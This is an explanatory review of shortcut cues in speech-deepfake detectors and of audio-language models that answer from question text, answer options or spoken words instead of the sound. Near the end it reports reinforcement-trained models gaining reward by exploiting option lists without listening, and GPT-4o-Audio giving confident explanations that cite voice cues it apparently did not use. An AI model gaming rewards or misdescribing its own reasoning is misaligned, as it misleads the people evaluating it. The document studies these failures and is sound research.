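cost = β × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The weight β depends on how serious each error is and how common fakes are. If a false acceptance is ten times as serious as a false rejection and 5% of recordings are fake, β is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything then has a detection cost of 1, and one that rejects everything has a detection cost of 1.9. Fixed thresholds often work badly on new data. For one detector in *WeDefense* (2026), the detection cost was 0.121 on the development recordings and 0.417 on the test recordings.

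### The silence before the voice

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for these detectors, and its 2019 dataset became a standard benchmark. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the dataset's genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Pauses of random length make text-to-speech systems harder to train, so developers usually cut the silence from their training recordings. As a result, the systems learn to start speaking almost immediately.

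To test how well the length of the opening silence could distinguish fake speech from real speech, the researchers trained a small network on that number alone. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12%.

They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself, under different conditions:

| EER | Whole recording | Random slices of 2.4 s | Start and end silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% |
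| CNN | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% |

A random slice often misses the start and end of a recording, so a network can't reliably use the silence there. With random slices, all three networks did worse than the one given only the length of the silence. Müller and colleagues also trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, which raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. Giving the networks the length of the silence as an extra input didn't improve performance, probably because they could already extract it from the audio.

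The content of a silence can also be a legitimate, though partial, cue to a fake. Silent stretches in a real recording contain faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may imitate badly. The length of a silence is still a spurious cue, because it depends on how someone prepared the recording and not on how the speech was made.

Negroni and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from the length of silences. Their detector adds up the outputs of five small "experts", each designed to detect one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as an overly smooth spectrum. Each output is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours "fake" and negative if it favours "genuine". For fakes from one generator, which combines Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN, the five experts' average outputs add up to −0.48, which slightly favours "genuine". A sixth expert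 that used only the lengths of silences added an average of +2.27, which made the total clearly positive. Over all the text-to-speech fakes in the test, adding this expert lowered the EER from 19.76% to about 12%. The researchers treat the improvement as a warning sign, because the additional correct answers depend on a peculiarity of the dataset.

### Trimming in training and in testing

Elabid and Arar measured the cue again in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026). They counted sound as silence if it was at least 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the recording. In the test part of the 2019 dataset, the median silence at the start was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. A simple classifier that used only the lengths of the silences at the start and end had an EER of 23.40% with this limit and 18.82% with a limit of 30 decibels.

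They then tested the same classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. The cue was reversed in this dataset, with a median of 0.00 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. The EER was between 49% and 58%, which is about chance or somewhat worse.

Trimming a recording might make it harder to classify even for a detector that ignores silence. To separate this effect from reliance on silence, Elabid and Arar trained detectors with and without trimming and tested each one both ways. The detectors were small classifiers on top of WavLM, a large network that had already learned general features of speech. These are the EERs for features from WavLM's fourth layer:

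| Training recordings | 2019 test, untrimmed | 2019 test, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

On the 2019 test, trimming silence raised the EER of the detector trained with silence by 6.27 percentage points, but raised that of the detector trained without it by only 0.62 points. The trimmed recordings are therefore only slightly harder to classify, and most of the first detector's increase comes from its reliance on silence. The result is similar for all twelve layers of WavLM.

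Even 5.99% may be too optimistic, because if a brief click comes before a pause, the software trims up to the click and leaves the pause in. A classifier using only the lengths of the remaining silences reached an EER of about 33%. Stricter trimming produced larger differences between the two detectors, but it may also have removed quiet speech.

Silence explains much less about the errors on In-the-Wild. A detector that treats long silence as a sign of a genuine recording should do badly there and improve when the silence is removed. But trimming the test recordings lowered the first detector's EER by only 0.63 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of its errors on new material must have other causes.

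The effect of trimming also depended on the generator. When Elabid and Arar trimmed both training and test recordings, the EER for one text-to-speech system rose from 3–4.5% to 20–29%, while for one voice conversion system it fell slightly. The text-to-speech system was the Tacotron 2 system for which Negroni and colleagues' silence expert produced its strongest evidence. Voice conversion starts from a recording of a real person, so it can carry over that person's pauses.

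### A hundred recordings and three detectors

The organisers of ASVspoof 5, the 2024 competition, removed the silence at the start and end of every test recording. The test set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 generation methods, some with added distortions designed to fool detectors. The organisers assigned each recording to one of 12 conditions, 11 of which involve a codec, software that compresses sound for storage or transmission.

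Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues used this dataset in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (June 2026) to compare the cues of three detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. All three start with a version of WavLM, which turns each 20 milliseconds of sound into a set of features, but they combine the features differently. Their EERs were 4.06%, 5.26% and 3.98%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) lists four commercial detectors with lower EERs, all below 1% on ASVspoof 5 data.

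The researchers picked 100 recordings on which all three detectors gave the same label:

- 60 that all three labelled correctly with high confidence (28 genuine, 32 fake)
- 20 that all three labelled wrongly with high confidence (10 genuine, 10 fake)
- 20 close to the threshold, half of them labelled correctly

To count as highly confident, a detector had to be right even at a threshold that produced less than 0.1% errors of the relevant kind. The researchers chose the confident errors in a similar way. If they used the same limit, a fake counted as a confident error only if it was among the roughly 540, out of more than half a million, that each detector scored as most genuine.

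### Integrated Gradients

To find the part of each recording that mattered, the researchers used Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a neutral input, called the baseline, and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step it measures how strongly the detector's score responds to each feature. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + α(h − h′)) / ∂hᵢ dα

Here F is the fake score, h is the list of the recording's features, h′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the recording). The derivative measures how fast the score changes with feature i at a given α.

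Suppose there are only two features and the score is their product. The baseline is (1, 1) and the recording is (3, 2), so the score rises from 1 to 6. The derivative with respect to the first feature is the value of the second, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the first feature's attribution is (3 − 1) × 1.5 = 3. The first feature averages 2 along the path, so the second feature's attribution is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2. The attributions add up to 5, which is the increase in the score. Apart from small errors in the calculation, attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores.

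Staněk and colleagues added up the attributions of all the features in each 20-millisecond frame, then smoothed the result over about 120 milliseconds. Positive values mark moments that raised the fake score, and negative values mark moments that lowered it.

They used the average frame of all the genuine training recordings as a baseline, calculated separately for each detector. Their claim that this isolates what distinguishes a fake from natural speech is too strong. The average combines vowels, consonants and pauses, so it probably resembles no real sound, and almost every frame of a genuine recording also differs from it. A pause may differ from it a lot just because most frames contain speech. If the detector's score is sensitive to that difference, the pause will get a large attribution whether or not anything is wrong with it.

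### What the annotators found

Three speech deepfake researchers listened to the recordings on headphones while looking at the spectrograms and attribution curves, which took about 40 hours in total. For each detector, they marked the part of the recording with the highest attribution and chose a type of cue from a list that included silence, breath, speech sounds, codec noise and local glitches. They also rated how concentrated the attribution was.

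AASIST seemed to respond mostly to the background and often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA's attributions peaked sharply at individual speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants. SLS responded to the ends of words, unnatural cuts and missing frequency bands. The detectors often agreed about breathing, which counted as evidence of a genuine recording if it sounded natural.

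These descriptions summarise the annotators' impressions. The paper doesn't report how many recordings received each type of cue or how often the annotators agreed, and the annotators could see the curves while deciding what they heard. The only recording the paper illustrates, a fake, doesn't fit the descriptions very well. AASIST's main cue there was an "s", which seems closer to the cues described for CA-MHFA, while SLS responded to the end of a word and the silence after it.

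Staněk and colleagues combined the three detectors, which should correct many errors if the detectors use different cues. The combination had an EER of 3.77%, barely better than the 3.98% of SLS alone. They think the gain was small because all three detectors perform poorly on heavily compressed audio.

### Compression and the shared errors

Most of the 20 confident errors involved heavy compression. The detectors gave high fake scores to genuine recordings that had passed through codecs such as AMR, which phone networks use. The attributions for these recordings were spread over the whole clip, and the annotators noted that the voice lacked depth and that even strong speech sounds had flat energy. Fakes from a ready-made version of the text-to-speech system YourTTS were also especially common among the confident errors.

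A detector that mistakes the effects of compression for signs of a fake would reject genuine recordings. This could explain ten of the 20 errors, but not the other ten, in which the detector accepted fakes. If most of the 20 errors involved heavy compression, at least one of the accepted fakes must have been heavily compressed. In such cases, the codec may have erased the traces that would have revealed the fake.

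The selection also favours causes that the three detectors share, because it excludes recordings that only AASIST got wrong. As expected from this selection, the detectors' cues looked very similar on the errors and very different elsewhere. Compression is common throughout the test set, so its frequency among 20 errors means little unless it is compared with its frequency in the whole set.

Other studies give mixed support for the importance of compression. The detector in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) recognised every type of fake in ASVspoof 5 almost perfectly, and its errors were on genuine test recordings. The paper attributes these errors to compression and states that only the genuine recordings went through codecs, but according to Wang and colleagues, who organised the competition, the fakes did too. Adding noise and echo to the training data helped, while adding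 speech compressed with one of the hardest codecs made little difference, so compression may be only part of the problem.

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports another detector's errors by codec and by generator. Its EER was between 2.88% and 3.49% for ten of the codec conditions and 4.48% for the most compressed one. Across generators, it ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%, and the hardest was the same version of YourTTS. The generator therefore affects EER much more than the codec does. But the EER for each codec is calculated with a threshold chosen for that codec, so it can't show whether the codec shifts all scores up or down. If a codec made every clip, genuine or fake, score as more likely to be fake by the same amount, its EER would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold could reject many genuine callers.

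Compressed speech still contains enough information to tell real from fake. The detector in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* was at least 99.69% accurate in each of 12 test conditions.

### When almost every fake passes

Staněk and colleagues tested their conclusions by editing the whole test set in four ways:

- **Silence:** They replaced the features of each silent frame with a mix of 10% of the original and 90% of the average silence in genuine recordings.
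- **Loud speech:** They replaced the features of the loudest frames with the average of the nearest quieter ones.
- **Frequency band:** They reduced the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz to a tenth.
- **Loudness range:** They made loud peaks quieter and then raised the volume of the whole recording by 10 decibels.

The edits changed the EERs as follows:

| EER after edit | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
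|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Silence | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud speech | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| Frequency band | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
| Loudness range | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

The researchers also counted errors at a fixed threshold, the one at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates both equaled the EER on the unedited recordings. Each cell below gives the two rates in that order.

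| Errors at fixed threshold | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 99.99% / 0.01% | 5.50% / 5.19% | 47.01% / 0.90% |
| Loud speech | 22.41% / 8.73% | 5.12% / 5.20% | 5.64% / 3.20% |
| Frequency band | 3.97% / 4.48% | 4.83% / 6.05% | 4.30% / 4.52% |
| Loudness range | 4.61% / 8.38% | 3.86% / 11.93% | 4.18% / 9.82% |

After the silence edit, AASIST accepted 99.99% of the fakes. Its cost, by the formula with β = 1.9, rose from 0.12 to 1.00, the same as accepting everything. But its EER rose by only about one percentage point, because the edit moved almost all the scores toward "genuine" and largely preserved their order. With a new threshold, AASIST would have separated edited fakes from edited genuine recordings nearly as well as before, so these errors don't prove that it depends on silence for almost everything.

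The edit itself partly determines the direction of that shift, because it fills the pauses with average silence from *genuine* recordings. Filling them with average silence from fakes instead would test this. If the scores then moved the other way by a similar amount, the original shift would mainly reflect the researchers' choice of filling.

The small rise in EER doesn't show that AASIST can manage without silence, because the edit keeps a tenth of the original. Suppose a detector uses only silence and labels a recording fake if it scores above 5. It gives a fake 8 and a genuine recording 3, and average genuine silence scores 1. If its scores follow the mixing formula, the edited fake gets 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 and the edited genuine recording gets 1.2. Both are below the threshold, so the detector accepts the fake, but the fake still scores higher than the genuine recording. A detector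 that relied entirely on silence could therefore have a false acceptance rate near 100% and an unchanged EER. Replacing the silent frames completely would be a better test, though the features of nearby speech might still contain some information about the pauses, because WavLM also uses the surrounding sound to compute each frame's features.

The comparison between detectors is more informative, because the same edit barely affected CA-MHFA. AASIST must therefore respond much more strongly to silent frames, which agrees with the annotations. The cue also differs from the silence length that Müller and colleagues identified in 2021, since the edit changes what the silences contain but not how long they last. Unnaturally clean silence can be a real flaw of synthetic speech, so AASIST isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

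The results for loud speech fit the annotations less well. AASIST is supposed to focus on the background, yet this edit raised its EER to 17.81%, by far the largest increase among the detectors. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treated the patched speech as a sign of a fake. But its false acceptances rose much more than its false rejections, so many patched fakes must have scored as more genuine. The simplest explanation is that AASIST also relies on the loud parts of speech to tell real from fake.

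CA-MHFA supposedly relies on individual speech sounds, but its EER fell slightly. This may be because an "s" is usually quieter than a vowel, so the edit probably left many of the sounds it relies on most unchanged. A more direct test of the annotations would have masked the exact frames with the highest attributions, and random frames as a control.

Reducing the loudness range made all three detectors reject more genuine recordings without accepting many more fakes. Audio engineers also call this edit "compression", although it discards no data. The researchers chose it because recordings with heavy file compression seemed to have flat energy, and the result supports the idea that the detectors treat flat energy as a sign of a fake. But the edit also made the recordings louder overall. Raising only the volume would show whether loudness caused some of the errors.

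### A causal graph for shortcuts

A detector that fails on compressed speech may have learned a shortcut, or it may just be facing conditions it never trained on. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, published in July 2026, try to tell these apart with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph starts with whatever produced the speech, which is either a human vocal tract or a generator. Three kinds of properties then shape the recording:

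- Intrinsic traces, such as errors that a generator makes whenever it builds a waveform. These are what a detector should learn.
- Pipeline choices, such as trimming silence or adjusting the volume. These tend to accompany certain generators, but they aren't part of what makes speech fake.
- Outside conditions, such as codecs and phone lines, which affect real and fake speech alike.

A detector computes internal features from a recording and uses them to predict a label. Rubio and colleagues call a pipeline choice a shortcut if it is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's features depend on it even among recordings with the same intrinsic traces. A domain shift, by contrast, is a difference in outside conditions between training and testing. It can lower accuracy even if the detector learned the right cues.

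One can check the first condition by measuring the dataset. Silence length separated real from fake speech well in the 2019 data but hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test set, where the organisers had trimmed the silences. The ASVspoof 5 training set still had the difference, so adding that set to a detector's training data can reinforce the shortcut.

To test the second condition, the researchers edited the test recordings. Adding silence shouldn't alter the traces that a generator left in the speech, so a changed label suggests that the detector is responding to silence. However, the added silence could also change how the detector processes the speech. Elabid and Arar found that adding digital silence to a recording changes WavLM's features for the speech itself, because the network adjusts its signals using averages over the whole recording. They didn't test XLS-R, the speech model that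 Rubio and colleagues used, and it may not have this problem.

### How large the effects were

Rubio and colleagues trained detectors in two main ways. In basic training, they added only artificial noise to the recordings. In broader training, they also trimmed silences, simulated codecs and added echo, among other changes. They then added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of test recordings and measured the relative increase in detection cost at a fixed threshold:

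relative increase = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

With silence at the start of the fakes, the relative increase was 63.73 for the basic detector and 0.49 for the broader one. Rubio and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude and conclude that the broader detector has become fully independent of the shortcut. But the basic detector's cost before the edit was only 0.004, and dividing by such a small number makes almost any increase look huge. Multiplying the figures back out gives the actual costs:

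| Training | Test set | Cost before | Relative increase | Cost after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2019 | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Basic, with ASVspoof 5 data | 2019 | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Broader | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Basic | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Broader | 2021 | 0.442 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The costs before the edit are rounded, so the first two rows are approximate. On the 2019 test, the silence still added about two and a half times as much to the basic detector's cost as to the broader detector's, not a hundred times as much. The basic detector also still had the lower cost after the edit.

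The added cost doesn't fully support two of the paper's other conclusions. Rubio and colleagues report that the effect of silence largely disappears on the 2021 test, but for the basic detector the added cost fell only from about 0.25 to 0.17. They also argue that more training data doesn't solve the problem if it has the same bias, but adding ASVspoof 5 data reduced the added cost of leading silence to about the same level as broader training did.

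The added silence may also have left the detectors with almost no speech to judge. They take 64,600 audio samples as input, about 4.04 seconds of sound, and four seconds of silence fill 64,000 of them. The paper doesn't state whether the software added the silence before or after cutting recordings to length. If it added the silence first and then kept the beginning, only 0.04 seconds of the original recording would remain.

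Two results suggest that this isn't the explanation, or at least not the main one. Silence at the end of a recording can't push out the beginning, yet it gave a relative increase of 43.73. And when the researchers added leading silence to both real and fake recordings, the basic detector's cost was again about 0.26. A detector that can't tell real from fake has a normalised cost of at least 1, so this one must still have picked up some difference between them. It also seems to have accepted some of the fakes without rejecting many genuine recordings, as one would expect if it took silence for a sign of genuine speech.

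Four seconds of silence is far longer than the silences in the training data, so some of the effect may come from how unusual the edited recordings are. Adding about 0.7 seconds of silence to the fakes, roughly the real difference between the two classes, would be a more realistic test.

Removing all frequencies below 2,000 Hz from real and fake recordings caused the largest relative increase in error in the study, 71.43 for one detector. For four of the five detectors, some change to the frequencies or added noise increased error more than any silence or noise at the start or end. Rubio and colleagues attribute the effect of removing low frequencies to the loss of real traces of the generator, not to a shortcut. This is reasonable, since most of the energy of a voice is in that range, but the increase in error alone can't confirm it.

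### Compression in the causal graph

Rubio and colleagues classify codecs as outside conditions, so in their framework, errors on compressed speech result from a domain shift. As evidence, they point out that codecs harmed the basic and broader detectors to a similar degree, while added silence affected them very differently. For the GSM phone codec, for example, the relative increases were 0.81 and 0.68. These figures have the same problem with unequal starting costs. Similar harm also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because detectors trained on the same speech may all have learned the same one.

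The direction of the errors is a better guide to the cues detectors use. In the experiment by Staněk and colleagues, reducing the loudness range mostly caused false rejections, which suggests that the detectors treat flat energy as evidence of a fake. If unfamiliar conditions only made speech harder to judge, errors of both kinds should have increased. Flat energy could be a partial cue, since some generators may produce it, but codecs produce it too. The detectors would then have learned to associate it with fake speech without learning that an ordinary phone call can also have it.

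## Audio-language models that answer without using the sound

A deepfake detector receives only a recording, so every cue it uses must be in the sound. An audio-language model also receives a written question whose wording can reveal the answer, and some of the model's answers hardly depend on the recording.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe three parts of an audio-language model: an acoustic encoder that turns the sound into features, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model that produces the answer. To use such a model as a classifier, someone gives it a recording and asks, for example, which animal is making the sound. The model either chooses from a list of options or answers in its own words. If it answers in its own words, a person or another model has to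 decide whether the answer matches the label.

The language model has usually been trained on a large amount of text before it processes any audio, so it may be able to predict the likely answer from the question alone. One question in MMAU, a common test for audio-language models, asks for the source of the "moo sound" in a recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* that a model can answer this without the audio.

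### Taking away the sound or the options

Researchers use several controls to find out where an answer came from:

| Control | What it helps to find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No audio | How often this model can answer from the text | A question about a missing recording is unusual |
| Silence of the same length | The same, with the audio input still in place | Silence can itself affect the answer |
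| A text-only language model | How easy the questions are to guess | Another model may guess differently |
| Part of the recording | Whether the model needs the whole clip | Several attempts per clip make lucky answers more likely |
| No answer options | Whether the model needs the list | The task is harder even for a good listener |

The weakness of the text-only control can change a study's conclusion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) examines recordings in which a speaker's words and voice naturally suggest different emotions. In all three collections, models given the audio made more errors when the mismatch was larger. When models were given only the transcripts, the direction of the effect in one collection depended on the model. Such comparisons should therefore use the same model for the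 audio and the transcripts.

### How much accuracy remains without audio

In April 2026, Foo and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on three benchmarks: MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. They define the text-prior rate as the share of a model's accuracy that remains when it gets no audio:

text-prior rate = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

Audio Flamingo 3 answered 75.0% of the MMAU questions correctly with the recordings and 60.9% without them. Its text-prior rate, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the recordings, was therefore 81.2%. The average rate for the eight models was 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro. Most models kept over 60% of their accuracy on MMAU and MMAU-Pro, but only three of the eight did on MMAR.

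These rates overstate how much the text reveals about the answers, because they include correct guesses. DeSTA-2.5 had a rate of 43% on MMAU, but its accuracy without audio was 28.1%, and random guessing among four options gives 25%. Subtracting 25 points from its accuracies with and without audio lowers the rate to 8%. The same subtraction lowers Audio Flamingo 3's rate to 72% and the rate calculated from the eight models' average accuracies to 45%.

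The correction matters even more for MMAR, where some questions have only two options. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) reports that random guessing would score 33.0% on MMAR and that the eight models averaged 34.2% without audio. On average, the models could infer very little from the questions alone, although the best one reached 44.1%.

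How much the recordings help the models also depends heavily on the kind of question. Without the recordings, average accuracy on the MMAU-Pro questions about speech fell from 57.6% to 33.0%, but on questions about other sounds it fell only from 44.5% to 41.6%.

Researchers studying a model's errors should therefore first repeat the question without the recording. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the cause is probably in the text, and searching the spectrogram for it is unlikely to help.

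Foo and colleagues also tested how much of each clip the models needed. They cut each clip into two, three, four and five parts, which made 14 fragments. Among the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, about 96% had at least one fragment that was enough for a correct answer. Guessing could produce a similar figure. A model that guessed independently among four options for each fragment would get at least one of five right 76% of the time, and at least one of 14 right 98% of the time. Average accuracy is better evidence. With half a clip, it was 68.3% on MMAU's questions about sounds, compared with 72.8% for the whole clip. On speech, it was 57.5%, compared with 67.2%.

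### Cues in the answer options

López and colleagues gave MMAU's questions and options to Gemma 3, a text-only language model. It answered 48.3% correctly, compared with 25.7% for random guessing.

They also reworded the options without changing their meaning or the recordings. When they reworded only the wrong options, Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on MMAU fell from 63.0% to as low as 27.1%. Rewording only the correct option raised it to as much as 78.2%.

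Length may explain part of this, because the reworded options were usually longer. The correct option was the longest in 45% of cases, so length was a useful hint that didn't depend on the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 chose the longest option 78% of the time when that option was correct and, the published figures imply, about 28% of the time when it was wrong. A model that made errors on 40% of questions and ignored length would choose any particular wrong option only about 13% of the time. The longer options may also have seemed more plausible for other reasons, such as extra detail.

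### The whistled nursery rhyme

A model can learn to use such hints better and so appear to hear better. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (October 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave models further training on questions about audio. One of their methods, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers and gets a reward for each one that matches the correct option, regardless of how it found that answer.

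One MMAU question has a ten-second recording of someone whistling and four nursery rhymes to choose from. Before the training, the model wrongly answered "London Bridge Is Falling Down". Afterward, it correctly answered "Mary Had a Little Lamb". By the usual scoring, the training corrected an error.

The researchers then replaced the whistling with silence, and the trained model still answered "Mary Had a Little Lamb". When they restored the whistling but removed the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". They also worded the question without options in six ways. Four versions mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song, and the trained model answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" to all four, whether the audio was whistling or silence. It never gave that answer to the two versions that mentioned neither.

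The model could have picked the correct title, "Mary Had a Little Lamb", from the list without using the whistling, so the corrected error isn't evidence that it recognizes the audio better. The training may have changed which of the four titles it tends to choose, and a new choice would be correct about a quarter of the time by luck.

Similar controls on whole benchmarks suggest that this was not an isolated case. Qwen2-Audio started with 45.2% on MMAU and improved as follows with GRPO:

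| Audio in training | Test condition | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real audio, with options | 14.8 |
| Real | Silence, with options | 11.2 |
| Silence | Real audio, with options | 7.6 |
| Real | Real audio, without options | 2.3 |

Part of the gain came from the model following instructions better. Before training, 17.2% of Qwen2-Audio's answers matched none of the options, and afterward 7.6% did. A model that starts choosing from the list will get some extra questions right even if it guesses.

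Chen and colleagues also sorted the individual errors that training had corrected. They left out questions that the original model got right in one of the control conditions. These are the numbers for Qwen2-Audio with GRPO on MMAU:

| | Correct without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with silence | 5 | 48 |
| Wrong with silence | 7 | 62 |

The whistling example is the same kind of case as the 48 in the top right. Chen and colleagues treat only the 7 in the bottom left as ideal corrections, which is too strict. People often recognise a tune only when they see its name in a list, so some of the 62 corrections in the bottom right could reflect better hearing. But lucky guesses would also mostly fall there, because a second guess is usually wrong.

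Changing the recording while keeping the same options would help show whether a model recognises the tunes or relies on the list. If someone whistled "London Bridge" instead, only a model that recognises the tunes should change its answer.

### When words and voice disagree

Speech carries words as well as sound, so what a speaker says can also mislead a model. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of someone saying "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice. A system that relies mainly on the words may label the speaker happy.

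In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested whether four audio-language models use tone of voice to recognize emotion. Three speech generators read each of 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, which made 1,248 clips. The researchers told the models to judge only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words.

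For sentences that named an emotion, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models identified the emotion of the voice 25% to 29% of the time. Each sentence had one voice that matched its words and three that didn't, so a model that ignored the voice and answered from the words would score 25%, the same as random guessing. The models' errors show that they relied on the words, because their answers matched the emotion in the words 80% to 100% of the time.

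The emotion in the voices was hard but possible to hear. Human listeners identified it in 39% to 62% of the clips, depending on the speech generator. A recogniser that used only acoustic information got about half right.

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of clips but counted only those in which words and voice disagreed. None of the seven models it tested got more than 14.6% right. Guessing would get 25% right, so something biased the models toward wrong answers. For GPT-4o-Audio, 64.7% of answers matched the words, and this rose to 99.7% when a written prompt also described the wrong emotion.

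Models also have trouble recognizing emotion when the words don't convey it. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on emotionally neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in emotional voices. The models tended to answer "neutral". Giving Qwen2.5-Omni a transcript as well as the recording lowered its accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript added no new words.

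### Failing to hear or failing to use the sound

A model that follows the words may be unable to detect the emotion in the voice, or it may detect it but give more weight to the words. Xiong and colleagues argue for the second explanation because their models had high "acoustic sensitivity". They measured this by counting how often a model's answer changed between correct and incorrect when a clip in which words and voice agree was compared with one in which they don't.

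This measure can't support their argument. A model that ignores the voice and answers "happy" whenever the words are happy would be correct when the voice is happy and wrong when it is sad. Because the verdict changes every time, the model would get a perfect sensitivity score without detecting any emotion in the voice. GPT-4o-Audio had a sensitivity of 94% and an accuracy of 0.4%, about what such a model would get.

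Removing the misleading text is a better test of whether a model can use the sound. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) tested five models on recordings paired with written text that contradicted them. The models followed the recording 18.0% of the time and the text 80.3% of the time. When the researchers removed only the contradictory text, the models gave the answer supported by the recording 76.6% of the time. In most of the errors, therefore, the models could have answered correctly without the text. An analysis of models' internal processing in *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) supports this, because information about the sound could still be recovered even when the text determined the answer.

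Misleading words are harder to remove when they are part of the recording. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) mixed everyday sounds with synthetic speech, such as a barking dog with a voice talking about a siren. Five models were 25 to 47 percentage points less accurate at identifying the sound when the speech contradicted it than when the speech agreed. That gap combines the gain from correct speech with the loss from false speech, so separating the two requires knowing the models' accuracy without speech.

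Speech could also cause errors by drowning out the other sounds. To check this, Wang and colleagues asked the models about the order of two sounds and played the speech only after both had finished. The models still made errors, so drowned-out sounds can't be the whole explanation. Telling models to rely on the environmental sounds sometimes helped, but in other cases they followed the speech less often without becoming more accurate.

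### Confidence during a conflict

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) reports that two models gave their answers about as high a probability when a written text contradicted the recording as when it agreed, and sometimes higher, although contradictory text sharply reduced their accuracy. High confidence therefore doesn't show that a model found strong evidence in the sound.

Those numbers come from inside the models, and the confidence a model states in words can be different. Xiong and colleagues describe GPT-4o-Audio's unsupported answers as typically confident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that text-only models' stated confidence on a hard test was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they gave to their answers. Audio-language models seem likely to overstate their confidence during a conflict too, but neither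 study measured that directly.

A model's uncertainty can still help find its errors. Grace and Wang found that switching from multiple-choice to open questions lowered average accuracy from 57.6% to 36.6%, but the best uncertainty measures still ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one about 70% of the time.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also mislead a model by describing something that isn't in the recording. The benchmark *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, September 2026) includes such questions for 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. One question asks how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. A model can avoid the error by answering that there is no cat or that it can't tell.

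All ten models gave unsupported answers to more than half of these questions about music and other sounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave unsupported answers to 73.6% of the music questions and 62.6% of the questions about other sounds, but only 9.5% of the speech questions. Its overall rate of 36.5% also includes questions about outside facts, such as who made a recording. Speech may be easier because the model can compare the question with the speaker's words.

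The researchers wrote the questions to provoke errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also judged answers against written descriptions of the clips, which may leave out sounds that are present. A model that counts meows in a doorbell clip might still answer "doorbell" if asked what sound the clip contains.

One of their experiments does suggest that the text was responsible for many of these answers. It used audio-aware decoding, which calculates at each word which words the model would favour without the recording, and lowers their scores. This reduced Kimi-Audio's overall rate of unsupported answers from 50.5% to 32.8% and MiMo-Audio's from 74.8% to 56.0%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%.

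### Can a model explain which cue it used?

Audio-language models can explain their answers, and reliable explanations would make it much easier to find the cues the models use. Xiong and colleagues give an example of an unreliable explanation. The speaker sounded happy, but the words and the prompt suggested anger. GPT-4o-Audio answered that the speaker was angry and mentioned "the intensity and sharpness in their voice". It seems to have based its description of the voice on the answer that the text suggested.

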